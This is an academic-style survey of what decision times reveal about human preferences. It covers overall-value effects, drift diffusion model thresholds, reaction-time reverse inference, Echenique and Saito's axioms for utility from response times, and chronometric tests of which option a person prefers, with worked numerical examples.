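People choose faster between two options they like than between two they like less, even when the options are equally close in value. This is probably the best-documented violation of sufficiency. Pirrone, Sala and Evans (2025), in *High-value decisions are made quickly, with no consistent effect on accuracy*, reanalysed 40 data sets on two-option choices. They measured overall value as the sum of the options' values and controlled for the difference between them. People chose about 3.5% faster when overall value was one standard deviation higher. Their accuracy did not change consistently, except in judgements of brightness, where it fell.

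Pairs of equally valuable options give the clearest test, because people should choose both options equally often whatever their overall value. In these pairs, an increase of one standard deviation in overall value made people about 4% faster. An increase of two standard deviations would shorten the time by about 8%, nearly as much as moving from a 50/50 pair to a 75/25 pair in the DDM. An experimenter who ignored overall value when interpreting decision times could easily mistake an even choice between two favourite snacks for a moderately clear preference.

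One explanation is that people are better at telling valuable options apart. *High-value decisions are fast and accurate, inconsistent with diminishing value sensitivity* (Shevlin, Smith and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments in which 44 people chose between snacks, 50 between abstract images, and 70 between arrays of coloured squares whose point values they had learned. Each person made 270 choices. When high-, middle- and low-value pairs were mixed, people were faster with high-value pairs than with middle-value ones in all three experiments. They were also more accurate, though the difference in accuracy was not significant for the squares. In the fitted DDM, the same difference in value produced a higher drift when both values were high.

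We would expect the opposite if an extra dollar mattered less to people who already had many. But as Pirrone and colleagues argue, better discrimination cannot be the whole explanation, because it should not speed up a choice between two equally valuable options.

Another possibility is that people are less careful when both options are good. *Single-trial dynamics explain magnitude sensitive decision making* describes this as a trade-off in which people give up a little accuracy rather than remain stuck on a difficult choice. People may also lose more by waiting when the rewards are larger. In the experiment reported in *Sensitivity of reaction time to the magnitude of rewards*, people took 3.71 seconds on average with high rewards and 3.96 seconds with low ones. This fits a model in which waiting reduces a reward by a proportion of its value, but not one in which each second subtracts a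 fixed amount.

To test whether people want to be less careful when choosing between good options, Shevlin and colleagues announced the value range before some blocks of 15 choices. If people cared less about choosing well between good options, the announcement should have made them hurry even more. Instead, it raised the estimated threshold for high-value choices relative to middle-value ones, although the evidence was weaker with the coloured squares. Pirrone and Tsetsos objected that high-value options might increase motivation instead of sensitivity, and that the design itself might have changed motivation. In their *Reply to Pirrone and Tsetsos* (2022), Shevlin and colleagues agreed that valuing options and deciding between them are distinct processes but maintained that high-value options increase sensitivity.

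In *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019) varied whether participants chose the best or the worst item from sets of four consumer goods. In two studies of 30 people each, when the goods were more valuable overall, participants were faster to choose the best and slower to choose the worst. The same reversal appeared in a follow-up study in which participants received one of the products.

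This result counts against the idea that good options excite people or make them impatient, and fits a model of leaky competing accumulators in which each option's input depends on how well it answers the question. Two good answers both produce strong inputs, so one of them reaches the threshold sooner, even if the difference is small. Pirrone and colleagues' simulations show that accuracy in such a model can rise or fall with overall value if thresholds fall over time. Allowing both outcomes makes the model consistent with the mixed evidence on accuracy, but harder to refute.

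Shevlin and colleagues found the effect of overall value in mixed blocks, so comparing menus within one person and mixing the trials does not remove it. The experimenter has to compare menus with similar overall value or include overall value when predicting decision times. Sufficiency may then hold approximately among menus that are about equally attractive.

### How far we can trust an estimated threshold

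Estimating each person's threshold is the natural way to correct for caution, but the estimate depends on the model. In Shevlin and colleagues' mixed blocks, the fitted thresholds were lower for high-value pairs, even though people could not have known which kind of pair was coming. Shevlin and colleagues suspect this result is an artefact of leaving attention out of the model.

*Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* (Ritz, Frömer and Shenhav, 2026) shows how such artefacts can arise. It reanalyses an experiment by Vassena and colleagues, in which 22 people had 750 milliseconds to choose between two bundles of images with known money values. Vassena and colleagues assumed that the threshold stayed constant during each choice, and concluded that people used lower thresholds for difficult choices. But if the threshold falls as the deadline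 approaches, difficult choices end at a lower threshold because they take longer. A model with constant thresholds will then wrongly attribute the lower threshold to the difficulty of the choice.

When Ritz and colleagues allowed thresholds to fall and the more valuable image in each bundle to have more weight, the result disappeared. If anything, people used higher thresholds for difficult choices. The researchers then simulated competing accumulators whose threshold followed the same path on every trial, and fitted DDMs to the simulated data. The fitted DDMs had lower thresholds for difficult choices and for high-value ones, even though the simulation contained no such differences.

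Estimated thresholds are more convincing when the experimenter deliberately changed people's caution, as Milosavljevic and colleagues did. When thresholds are used to explain small differences between trials in the same block, we should first check that models without those differences cannot produce the same times.

### Choices that are not worth the effort

In the DDM with a fixed threshold, closer choices always take longer. *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (Gonçalves, 2024) shows that this need not be true if people recognise how difficult a problem is and adjust their threshold to it. For example, someone who sees that a problem is hopeless has no reason to spend time on it.

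In the model, one of two answers is correct, and the person pays a cost *c* for each second of thought. The signal-to-noise ratio *s* measures how informative each second is, so a lower *s* means a more complex problem. If both answers are equally likely at the start, a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth nothing, the best policy is to stop when the log-odds ℓ in favour of either answer satisfy

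ℓ + (exp(ℓ) − exp(−ℓ))/2 = *s*²/*c*.

The average time is then ℓ(2P − 1)/(2*s*²), where P is the probability of being right. The table shows the results for a prize of $1 and a cost of 10 cents per second. Its last column shows how long a DDM with a fixed threshold takes at the same accuracy, as a share of the time for a 50/50 pair.

| *s* | Probability of being right | Time when the threshold adjusts | Relative time with a fixed threshold |
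|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 60% | 0.49 s | 0.99 |
| 0.49 | 75% | 1.13 s | 0.91 |
| 0.72 | 87% | 1.36 s | 0.78 |
| 1.11 | 95% | 1.07 s | 0.61 |
| 2.33 | 99% | 0.42 s | 0.43 |

A person who is right 60% of the time decides almost as quickly as one who is right 99% of the time. More informative evidence makes it worthwhile to wait for greater certainty, but it also brings that certainty sooner. In this example, decisions take longest when the person is right about 87% of the time, whatever the prize or the cost of time.

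Sufficiency and continuity hold here as long as the prize and the cost of time stay the same. Monotonicity fails, because a more even choice doesn't necessarily take longer. Positivity also fails in the extreme case where thinking provides no information, because the person guesses at once and choosing between two options takes no longer than having only one.

Gonçalves shows that some non-monotonicity remains in a broad class of models in which information is costly and decision time rises with the amount spent on it. Decision time may have more than one peak, however, unless the cost of information takes a suitable form.

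The prediction is less worrying for simple preferences than for complicated problems, since people usually don't know at the start that two snacks or lotteries are about equally good. In a later version of the paper, Gonçalves (2026) adds that more complex problems do take longer if people don't adjust their stopping rule to complexity. Mixing trials therefore helps when the difficulty is hidden, but not with problems that people can immediately see are hard, such as forty pages of pension terms.

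In the model, more able people always choose better, but they decide faster than others on simple problems and more slowly on very complex ones, where others give up. *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* similarly reports that people with higher intelligence were faster only on simple tests and took longer to reach correct solutions on hard ones.

The frequencies of one person's repeated choices will usually distinguish an easy problem from a hopeless one. But when each person chooses only once, a group that splits 50/50 and answers quickly may consist of people with clear but opposite preferences, or of people who are guessing. Gonçalves proposes paying everyone an extra cent to choose one of the options. The payment changes more choices in a complex problem, because people who are unsure are easier to sway. Comparing two problems this way requires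 groups with the same distribution of preferences.

### Does a quick choice show intuition?

Some psychologists divide thinking into fast, intuitive processes and slow, deliberate ones, and have used decision times to tell which kind produced a choice. AlphaGalileo's *Complex decisions*, a press release about a 2026 study of chess, suggests that a short decision time could indicate strong intuition, but it could also mean that the position was easy.

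*Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues, 2015) shows how a faster choice can be mistaken for a more intuitive one. In one experiment, 25 people each made 70 choices between keeping more money for themselves and giving more to someone else. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1, but the options tended to favour selfishness, and people chose the selfish option 64% of the time. Once the researchers controlled for the estimated utility difference, the two kinds of choice took equally long.

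The DDM can produce this result even if selfish and generous choices from any given pair are equally fast. Suppose someone makes ten choices from a pair where they pick the selfish option 90% of the time, taking 0.73 seconds per choice, and ten from a pair where they pick each option half the time, taking 1 second per choice. The selfish choices take 0.83 seconds on average and the generous ones 0.96, because most of the generous choices come from the second, harder pair.

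Krajbich and colleagues also created a difference in decision times by selecting questions. They analysed 41 people's choices between $25 now and a larger amount later. Across all 216 questions, people took about as long to choose the immediate $25 as the later amount. In the 140 questions that made waiting less attractive, they chose the immediate $25 about a tenth of a second faster than the later amount. An experimenter who had asked only those 140 questions might have concluded that impatience is intuitive.

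Their last experiment addressed an influential claim by Rand, Greene and Nowak that people cooperate intuitively. Groups of four each received 40 points per person, and everyone decided how many to contribute to a common pool. In the original experiment, every point contributed returned half a point to each member, and faster people contributed more. Krajbich and colleagues repeated it with 175 people and three different returns:

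| Return to each member per point | Average contribution | Faster half of people | Slower half of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

Faster people contributed less when contributing was expensive and more when it was cheap, though the difference at 0.5 was not statistically significant. These results fit the simpler explanation that people respond quickly when they clearly prefer one option. If cooperation were always the fast response, faster people should have contributed more in all three versions.

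This does not refute the division between two kinds of thinking. In *Rethinking fast and slow*, Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) distinguish processes that a stimulus triggers automatically from those that depend on working memory, whatever their speed. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann also mention the objection that the faster of two responses may still be slow enough to involve deliberation, which could easily be true of the selfish choices that took 2.8 seconds.

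Imposing a time limit tests intuition better than comparing people who chose their own pace, because it changes the time without changing the question. But if people cooperate more under a time limit, that doesn't show they have a separate intuitive process. A single process of gathering evidence could produce the same shift, because a time limit lowers the threshold of evidence needed to make a choice, and an initial bias towards cooperation has more influence when that threshold is low.

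## Inferring utility differences from decision times when choices are consistent

People always choose 6 cents over 5 cents and $500 over nothing. Both choices have a probability of 100%, so if utility differences depended only on choice probabilities, the extra cent would be worth as much as the $500. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, called this "intuitively absurd". They suggested exempting choices that always go the same way, but did not work out how the axioms would have to change.

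When choices always go the same way, decision times might still distinguish pairs with small utility differences from pairs with large ones, just as they distinguish close digits from distant ones in Moyer and Landauer's experiment. The model in *Algorithmic Decision Processes* doesn't allow for this, because Baldassi and colleagues assume that such choices take no time apart from non-decision time. If decision times do differ between these pairs, they contain information that the choice probabilities don't.

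Economists have traditionally denied that choices show anything about strength of preference, a view that Baccelli and Mongin (2016) call ordinalism in *Choice-based cardinal utility*. On this view, a utility function records only the order of the options, so utilities of 1, 2 and 3 mean the same as 1, 2 and 300. In 1935 the economist R. G. D. Allen wrote that comparisons of intensity could rest only on introspection or on asking people about their experiences, but decision times offer another source of evidence.

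### Echenique and Saito's axioms

Echenique and Saito (2017), in *Response Time and Utility*, asked when a person's choices and decision times fit the formula

f(t(*x*, *y*)) = u(*x*) − u(*y*).

Here t(*x*, *y*) is the time the person takes to choose *x* over *y*, u is utility, and f converts decision times into utility differences. The person is never indifferent and, for each pair, always makes the same choice in the same amount of time. If the person chooses *x* over *y*, then t(*y*, *x*) is undefined.

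Write *x* ≻ *y* when the person chooses *x* over *y*, and suppose that bigger differences make choices faster, so that f is decreasing. The axioms are:

- Completeness: the person chooses one option from every pair. For any different *x* and *y*, either *x* ≻ *y* or *y* ≻ *x*.
- Transitivity: the choices form a ranking. If *x* ≻ *y* and *y* ≻ *z*, then *x* ≻ *z*.
- Monotonicity: options further apart in the ranking take less time. If *x* ≻ *y* ≻ *z*, then t(*x*, *y*) > t(*x*, *z*) and t(*y*, *z*) > t(*x*, *z*).
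- Time transitivity: two large gaps add up to a larger gap than two small ones. Suppose *x* ≻ *y* ≻ *z* and *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *c*. If t(*x*, *y*) ≤ t(*a*, *b*) and t(*y*, *z*) ≤ t(*b*, *c*), then t(*x*, *z*) ≤ t(*a*, *c*).
- Richness: inside any gap we can mark off any smaller gap, starting from either end. If t(*x*, *y*) < t(*x*′, *y*′), there are options *z* and *w* with t(*x*, *z*) = t(*x*′, *y*′) = t(*w*, *y*).
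- The Archimedean axiom: enough copies of a small gap, laid end to end, exceed any large one. For any *x* ≻ *y* and *z* ≻ *w*, there is a chain *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, with each option chosen over the one before it, such that every step takes t(*x*, *y*) and t(*z*, *w*) > t(*x*ₙ, *x*₁).

If the options satisfy richness and the Archimedean axiom, the other four conditions hold exactly when some utility function and some decreasing f fit the data. The proof ranks pairs by decision time and then applies a theorem from measurement theory. To measure a utility difference this way, we pick a smaller difference as the unit, find a chain of options spaced one unit apart, and count how many units fit into the larger difference.

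The Archimedean axiom is stronger than necessary. As written, it implies that no pair has the largest gap, so there can't be both a best and a worst option. The measurement theorem requires only that any chain of equal steps inside a fixed gap be finite.

### A utility scale for four drinks

Suppose Clara, David and Emma all rank hot chocolate above coffee, coffee above tea, and tea above herbal tea. They always choose the drink they rank higher, and their (invented) decision times in seconds are as follows.

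| Choice | Clara | David | Emma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate over coffee | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Coffee over tea | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Tea over herbal tea | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Chocolate over tea | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Coffee over herbal tea | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Chocolate over herbal tea | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Clara takes 2.0 seconds to choose coffee over tea and the same to choose tea over herbal tea, so the two utility gaps are equal. If herbal tea has a utility of 0 and tea has 1, coffee has a utility of 2. She takes as long to choose chocolate over coffee as coffee over herbal tea, so chocolate is 2 above coffee and has a utility of 4. The remaining times fit this scale because she decides faster as the gap grows, taking 2.0, 1.5, 1.2 and 1.0 seconds for gaps of 1, 2, 3 and 4.

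We found this scale without assuming a formula for f. Clara's time halves as the utility difference quadruples, but the axioms would allow any other decreasing relation. Adding half a second of non-decision time to every choice would leave the utilities unchanged, whereas in the DDM it can lead an experimenter to reject a correct model.

David's times match Clara's except that he chooses coffee over herbal tea in 1.1 seconds. His times satisfy monotonicity but break time transitivity. The utility gap between chocolate and tea is the sum of a gap with a 1.5-second decision time and one with a 2.0-second decision time, while the gap between coffee and herbal tea is the sum of two gaps with 2.0-second decision times. Shorter times indicate larger gaps, so David should choose between chocolate and tea faster than between coffee and herbal tea. He takes 1.2 seconds instead, so no utility scale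 fits his data.

Under Echenique and Saito's theorem, a person's scale is unique except for its zero point and its unit, like a temperature scale. We can say that Clara's gap between chocolate and coffee is twice her gap between coffee and tea, but not that it is bigger than someone else's gap.

Even the first comparison depends on the form of the equation. If herbal tea has a value of 1, tea 2, coffee 4 and chocolate 16, the ratio of two values fits Clara's times as well as the difference between utilities did. Baccelli and Mongin call a utility function relatively cardinal when it is unique in this way only for a given format of representation. We can't tell from the times which format is right.

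### Testing the formula with a finite experiment

No experiment can satisfy richness, which requires infinitely many options. Without it, the other axioms can hold even when no utility scale exists, as in Emma's case. She chooses chocolate over coffee faster than tea over herbal tea (1.8 seconds against 2.0), so the utility gap between chocolate and coffee would have to be larger. Adding the gap between coffee and tea to both would put chocolate and tea further apart than coffee and herbal tea, so Emma should choose between chocolate and tea faster. But she takes longer (1.3 seconds against 1.2).

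Time transitivity misses this because it only compares upper gaps with upper gaps and lower gaps with lower gaps. Emma's gap between chocolate and coffee is larger than her gap between tea and herbal tea but smaller than her gap between coffee and tea, so the axiom does not apply.

Echenique and Saito replace it with a condition called compensation, which uses the fact that utility gains and losses cancel out when we return to where we started. Take Emma from herbal tea up to coffee, up to chocolate, down to tea and back down to herbal tea. The steps up correspond to choices of 1.2 and 1.8 seconds, and the steps down to choices of 1.3 and 2.0 seconds. We can pair each loss with a faster choice in the other direction, which means a bigger gain:

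- the loss from chocolate to tea (1.3 s) with the gain from herbal tea to coffee (1.2 s);
- the loss from tea to herbal tea (2.0 s) with the gain from coffee to chocolate (1.8 s).

Emma would have gained utility overall while ending up with the drink she started with, which is impossible. The same circle exposes David.

In general, compensation rules out any cycle in which we can pair every loss with a different gain that took no longer, and either at least one of those gains took strictly less time than its paired loss or a gain is left over. With finitely many options and a choice from every pair, this condition holds exactly when a utility function and a decreasing f fit the data. It also rules out circular choices, because choosing *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x* creates a cycle with only gains.

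Offering every pair becomes impractical as the number of options grows, since 20 options make 190 pairs. When some pairs are missing, the experimenter has to consider several cycles together. Suppose a person has chosen among four drinks and among four snacks, but never between a drink and a snack. Two routes from the best drink to the worst have the same total utility gap, so the gaps behind a 1.0-second and a 2.0-second choice add up to the same amount as those behind a 1.3-second and a 1.6-second choice. For the snacks, the gaps at 1.2 and 1.5 seconds have the same sum as those at 1.1 and 2.1 seconds.

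Each equation can hold by itself, but they can't all hold together. Adding them implies that the gaps at 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds have the same total as those at 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 2.1 seconds, even though every gap in the first group is larger than its counterpart in the second. Under Echenique and Saito's most general theorem, a gain in one cycle can therefore compensate for a loss in another.

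The unknowns are a utility for each option and a gap for each observed time, and the conditions on them are linear equations and inequalities. Standard algorithms can therefore quickly determine whether a solution exists, without anyone searching through the cycles by hand.

A finite experiment usually gives a range for each utility instead of an exact value. Clara's scale was exact only because some of her times were equal. If she took 1.9 seconds to choose between coffee and tea, and 1.4 seconds to choose between coffee and herbal tea, all six times would differ. With chocolate at 1 and herbal tea at 0, we would know only that coffee lies between 0.5 and 0.67 and tea between 0 and 0.33. More options would normally narrow these ranges.

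We think noise in the times is a more serious problem. Echenique and Saito present their model as a first step and acknowledge that real decision times look random. In David's data, the conclusion depends on a difference of a tenth of a second. If his individual times had a standard deviation of half a second, an experimenter would need about 400 repetitions of each of the two choices for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and by then David would be answering from memory.

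### Why Debreu's axioms do not carry over directly

Debreu had already derived utility differences from choice probabilities in 1958. In his representation,

P(*a*, *b*) ≥ P(*c*, *d*) exactly when u(*a*) − u(*b*) ≥ u(*c*) − u(*d*).

Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, restates the conditions that guarantee such a utility function. P(*a*, *b*) and P(*b*, *a*) must sum to 1. The quadruple condition requires that P(*a*, *b*) ≥ P(*c*, *d*) exactly when P(*a*, *c*) ≥ P(*b*, *d*), because the corresponding inequality between utility differences can be rearranged in the same way. Solvability requires that for any probability between P(*a*, *b*) and P(*a*, *c*), inclusive, there is some option that *a* is chosen over with exactly that probability.

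We can't simply replace the probabilities in the quadruple condition with decision times. Let *a* be chocolate, *b* herbal tea, *c* coffee and *d* tea. The condition then refers to the probability of choosing herbal tea over tea. If choices are noisy, this might be 10%, which is below one half and so shows that the utility difference is negative. But Clara never chooses herbal tea over tea, so there is no decision time for that choice. Her 2.0 seconds for the opposite choice shows the size of the utility difference but not its sign, and unlike the two probabilities, the times for the two directions need not add up to a constant.

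Echenique and Saito consider filling in the missing numbers by picking a constant T longer than every decision time, treating t/T as the probability of the chosen option, and giving the other option 1 − t/T. The quadruple condition would then require Clara's 1.5 seconds for chocolate over coffee to be at most T − 2.0. She violates the condition if T is 3 seconds and satisfies it if T is 4, although her behaviour is the same.

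This is a good objection to that conversion, but a different conversion avoids it. If the chosen option gets probability 1 − t/(2T), every chosen option has a probability above one half and every rejected option has one below it. The order of the made-up probabilities then no longer depends on T, and Clara satisfies the quadruple condition whatever T is. Debreu's approach still would not help with real experiments, because finite data cannot satisfy solvability and, as Ryan notes, Dana Scott showed in 1964 that the quadruple condition is not enough without it.

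### Do larger differences make choices faster or slower?

Echenique and Saito also prove all their results for increasing f, with the inequalities between times reversed. Decision times would rise with the utility difference if people knew how much was at stake but not which option was better, because they would not bother to think about small differences. Gonçalves's model of complex problems relies on a similar idea.

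Whether f is increasing or decreasing determines which utility difference we infer is larger. If someone takes 1 second to choose chocolate over coffee and 2 seconds to choose tea over herbal tea, the first difference is larger if f is decreasing and smaller if f is increasing. These two choices fit either case, but choices among three ranked options can show which is true, provided one of them is. If choosing chocolate over tea takes less time than both chocolate over coffee and coffee over tea, only a decreasing f fits.

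The evidence mostly supports a decreasing f. *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay* reports an experiment on social choices in which decision times fell as the estimated utility difference grew, both with and without time pressure. The relation was weak and not statistically significant when people had to wait before answering, but many of them had probably decided before the wait ended.

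Birnbaum and Jou (1990), in *A Theory of Comparative Response Times and "Difference" Judgments*, compared decision times with people's ratings of differences. Their subjects learned adjectives describing imaginary people, rated how much pairs of these people differed in likeableness, and pressed a key to show which of the two was more, or less, likeable. A single scale of likeableness could describe both the ratings and the times, which gives some support to treating times as a measure of differences.

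In the same experiments, some effects did not fit the formula. People were faster when a pair included someone from the end of the scale, and when the question suited the pair, as when they picked the more likeable of two likeable people. The difference between two people does not change with the question, so something else must also affect the time. If the tendency to choose quickly between two good options acts like a stretching of the scale at the top, the times will pass every test but still exaggerate the differences between good options.

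### Koida's model of resolving a conflict

Koida (2012), in *A Survey on Decision Time*, describes a model in which choices take time because people have conflicting values. At any moment the person considers a set of utility functions, and can rank two options only if all of these functions agree. The set shrinks as the person thinks, so options that have been ranked stay ranked. The decision time is the first moment the person can rank the two options.

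Suppose a person scores flats on location and price. Flat A is 3 points better than flat B on location and 2 points worse on price, so A is better overall if location gets at least 40% of the weight. At the start, the person considers every weight on location from 0 to 100%. The range then narrows to 25–75% after one period, 33–67% after two, and 40–60% after four, when the person can choose A. If A were only 1 point worse on price, a weight of 25% would be enough and the choice would take one period.

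A third flat, C, is 3 points worse than B on location and 2 points better on price. A is therefore 6 points better than C on location and 4 points worse on price, so the critical weight is again 40% and the choice again takes four periods. But A's overall advantage over C is twice its advantage over B. In Echenique and Saito's model, the person would have to choose A over C faster than A over B, so these times violate monotonicity.

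In Koida's model, decision time depends on the direction of the difference between two options, not on its size. The choice takes longer when the difference makes a smaller angle with the line along which options are equally good in the long run. If we hold A fixed and improve B until the two are almost equally good, this angle shrinks and the decision time grows, so the model can also account for the usual finding that close choices are slow.

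In the model, people immediately choose an option that is better in every respect, however small its advantage. Koida links this to an experiment by Tversky and Shafir, who found that people declined to choose more often when each option was better in some way than when one was better in every way. But the model then predicts a decision time of zero for both 6 cents over 5 cents and $500 over nothing, so times could not distinguish these choices any better than probabilities do. An experimenter could compare the two theories by timing people's choices between flats like A, B and C, which requires at most three pairs.

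## Inferring the preferred option when choices are noisy

Echenique and Saito's axioms apply to people who always make the same choice from the same pair. When a person's choices vary, economists usually assume that the person prefers the option they choose more often. This is correct only if the noise in utility has a suitable shape, which nobody can observe directly. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found a condition on decision times that can show which option the person prefers without any assumption about that shape.

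### How skewed noise misleads

In a random utility model, the utility difference between *x* and *y* varies randomly from one occasion to the next, and the person chooses whichever option has the higher utility at that moment. This noise averages to zero, so the average difference is u(*x*) − u(*y*), and *x* is the better option if this is positive.

Suppose *x* is better by 1 on 60% of occasions and *y* is better by 2 on the other 40%. The person chooses *x* more often, but *x*'s average advantage is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so *y* is better overall.

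This kind of skew can arise naturally. In an example by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, a person chooses between $1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of $20. The utility of an amount *m* is *m* to the power α, and α varies evenly between 0.4 and 1.4 as the person feels more or less willing to take risks. The lottery's utility exceeds that of the certain dollar by 20^(α−1) − 1, which is negative whenever α is below 1. The person therefore takes the dollar 60% of the time. But the dollar is never better by more than 0.83, while the lottery is sometimes better by as much as 2.31, and on average the lottery is better by 0.05. An economist who assumed symmetric noise would conclude that the person prefers the dollar. (The example treats utilities on different occasions as comparable, as any average of them must.)

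If the noise can have any shape, we cannot tell from choice probabilities alone which option is better. As long as the person sometimes chooses each option, we can make either one better on average by increasing the size of the differences in its favour, without changing the choice probabilities.

### Which option leads by every moment?

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues add a chronometric function to the random utility model. On each occasion, the sign of the utility difference determines the choice, and the function converts the size of the difference into a decision time. The function can have almost any decreasing shape, but it must be the same for both options. The time depends on the difference on that occasion, not on the average difference, so choices of *x* can be faster or slower than choices of *y*.

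Theorem 1 gives a condition under which choices of *y* are too slow for rare, strong feelings to make *y* the better option. Let *p* be the probability of choosing *x*. If, for every time *t*,

share of *y*-choices made by *t* ≤ *p*/(1 − *p*) × share of *x*-choices made by *t*,

then u(*x*) is at least as high as u(*y*), and strictly higher if the inequality is strict at some *t*. When we multiply both sides by 1 − *p*, the left side becomes the proportion of all occasions on which the person has chosen *y* by time *t*, and the right side becomes the same proportion for *x*. The condition therefore means that *x* leads *y*, or is level with it, in choices made by every *t*.

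Suppose Frank and Grace each choose *x* 60 times and *y* 40 times. The table counts their choices by how long they took.

| Made within | Frank: *x* | Frank: *y* | Lead of *x* | Grace: *x* | Grace: *y* | Lead of *x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 14 | −8 |
| 2 s | 24 | 22 | 2 | 20 | 26 | −6 |
| 3 s | 46 | 34 | 12 | 44 | 34 | 10 |
| 4 s | 60 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 20 |

Frank's data pass, provided *x* also leads at the times in between. He makes 40% of his *x*-choices within 2 seconds, so the limit for *y*-choices is 1.5 × 40% = 60%, and he is close to it at 55%. Between 1 and 2 seconds he chooses *y* more often than *x*, but his earlier choices favor *x* by enough that *x* still leads at 2 seconds. Grace's data fail because she makes 35% of her *y*-choices within 1 second, above the limit of 1.5 × 10% = 15%.

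We can see why the condition works by converting times into utility differences. Suppose choices in the first second come from a difference of 4, and choices in the next three seconds come from differences of 3, 2 and 1. The average difference in favour of *x* is then 0.40 for Frank and 0.16 for Grace. If the quickest choices instead come from a difference of 10, Frank's average rises to 0.76 but Grace's falls to −0.32. More generally, if the four differences are d₁ > d₂ > d₃ > d₄ > 0, Frank's average is

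[6(d₁ − d₂) + 2(d₂ − d₃) + 12(d₃ − d₄) + 20d₄]/100.

The numbers 6, 2, 12 and 20 are the leads of *x* in the table. Each is multiplied by a positive quantity, so Frank's average is positive whatever the chronometric function is. Grace's average has the same form, but two of her leads are negative, so either option could be better for her. We can't tell which from her data, by any method, without knowing more about the noise or the chronometric function.

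At the end of the data, the lead of *x* depends only on the choice probabilities, so the test can pass only for an option that the person chooses at least half the time. It can only confirm the majority choice or be inconclusive. In the lottery example it is inconclusive, because the person takes the lottery in all the quickest choices but takes the dollar more often overall. The test therefore avoids the mistaken conclusion that the dollar is better, but it does not establish that the lottery is better.

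Decision times can show which option a person prefers even when the person chooses each one half the time. If the person is consistently faster when choosing *x*, then *x* is strictly better. An economist who assumed symmetric noise and ignored decision times would conclude that the person was indifferent.

### Why symmetric models and the DDM always pass

If *x* is better and the noise is symmetric, the utility differences centre on a positive number, so a large difference in favour of *x* is more likely than an equally large one in favour of *y*. For example, if the differences are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, *x* is better by more than 2 on 31% of occasions and *y* is better by more than 2 on 7%. The choices made by time *t* are those in which the difference exceeded a given size, so *x* has been chosen more often than *y* by every *t*. The usual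 logit and probit models have symmetric noise, so their data always pass the test, whatever the chronometric function.

Data from a DDM also pass the test if the thresholds are equally far from the starting point, whether they stay constant or fall over time. Because the paths of evidence to the two thresholds are mirror images, the better option is the more likely choice at every moment. This more than satisfies the test, which only requires *x* to lead in the running total of choices.

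With enough data, economists who believe in one of these models therefore lose nothing by using the test. If a large data set clearly fails the test, that is evidence against all of these models.

A pass is less reliable when the person starts with a bias. The traveller in the earlier example likes the car and the airplane equally but drives 75% of the time out of habit. The habit makes choices of the car both more frequent and faster. By any given time, the traveller is therefore more likely to have chosen the car than the airplane, and the test wrongly shows a strict preference for the car. The same error can occur if the traveller likes the airplane slightly better. The data don't reveal the error, because any choices and times from a single pair fit some random utility model with a chronometric function, as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove. In this case the model would represent the habit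 as utility.

### Comparing two options through a third

Decision times become more informative if we are willing to assume more about the noise.

| Assumption about the noise | What choices alone reveal | What decision times add |
|---|---|---|
| It averages zero | Nothing | The better option in a pair that passes the test |
| It is also symmetric in every pair | The better option in each observed pair | The better of two options that the person never compared |
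| It also has the same distribution in every pair | The better of two options that the person never compared | How often the person would choose each of them |

Suppose a person has chosen between an apple and a cracker, and between a banana and a cracker, but never between the apple and the banana. If the noise is symmetric, choosing each fruit over the cracker more than half the time shows that the person prefers both fruits to the cracker, but not which fruit they prefer. They might choose the apple more consistently only because that comparison is less noisy.

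If choices were free of noise, we could conclude that the fruit the person chose faster was the better one. When choices are noisy, it is not obvious which time to compare. Theorem 2 shows that neither the mean nor the median is right in general, and that the correct percentile depends on the choice probability.

In their 2018 working paper, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use the (1 − *p*)/*p* percentile of the times for the more popular option, which is the 25th percentile at *p* = 0.8 and the 67th at *p* = 0.6. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani restate the theorem in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times* and explain that the version published in 2021 uses the 1/(2*p*) percentile, which is the 62.5th at *p* = 0.8 and the 83rd at *p* = 0.6.

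Both versions are correct. Let *v* be the average utility difference between a fruit and the cracker. With symmetric noise, the difference exceeds *v* on half of all occasions, and on those occasions the person chooses the fruit fastest. The published percentile is the time by which the person has chosen the fruit on half of all occasions, so it equals the decision time for a difference of exactly *v*.

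In the working paper's version, we count the person's cracker choices and find the decision time within which they made the same number of fruit choices. By symmetry, differences below zero are as common as differences above 2*v*, so this time equals the decision time for a difference of 2*v*. Under either version, a shorter time indicates a larger *v*.

The median can mislead. For example, suppose the decision time in seconds is 1 divided by the size of the utility difference. The noise is normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for the choice between the apple and the cracker, and 2 for the choice between the banana and the cracker.

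| | Apple over cracker | Banana over cracker |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility difference | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Choice probability | 80% | 60% |
| Median time when choosing the fruit | 0.91 s | 0.64 s |
| 1/(2*p*) percentile | 1.19 s | 1.96 s |
| (1 − *p*)/*p* percentile | 0.60 s | 0.98 s |

The median decision time is shorter for the banana, although the apple is better, because larger noise produces more extreme differences and so more very quick choices. Both percentiles rank the fruits correctly.

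Decision times would also identify the better option when choice probabilities are misleading. If the banana were better than the cracker by 1.05 on average, with the same noise, the person would choose it over the cracker only 70% of the time. The published percentile would be 0.95 seconds, which correctly indicates that the banana is now better than the apple.

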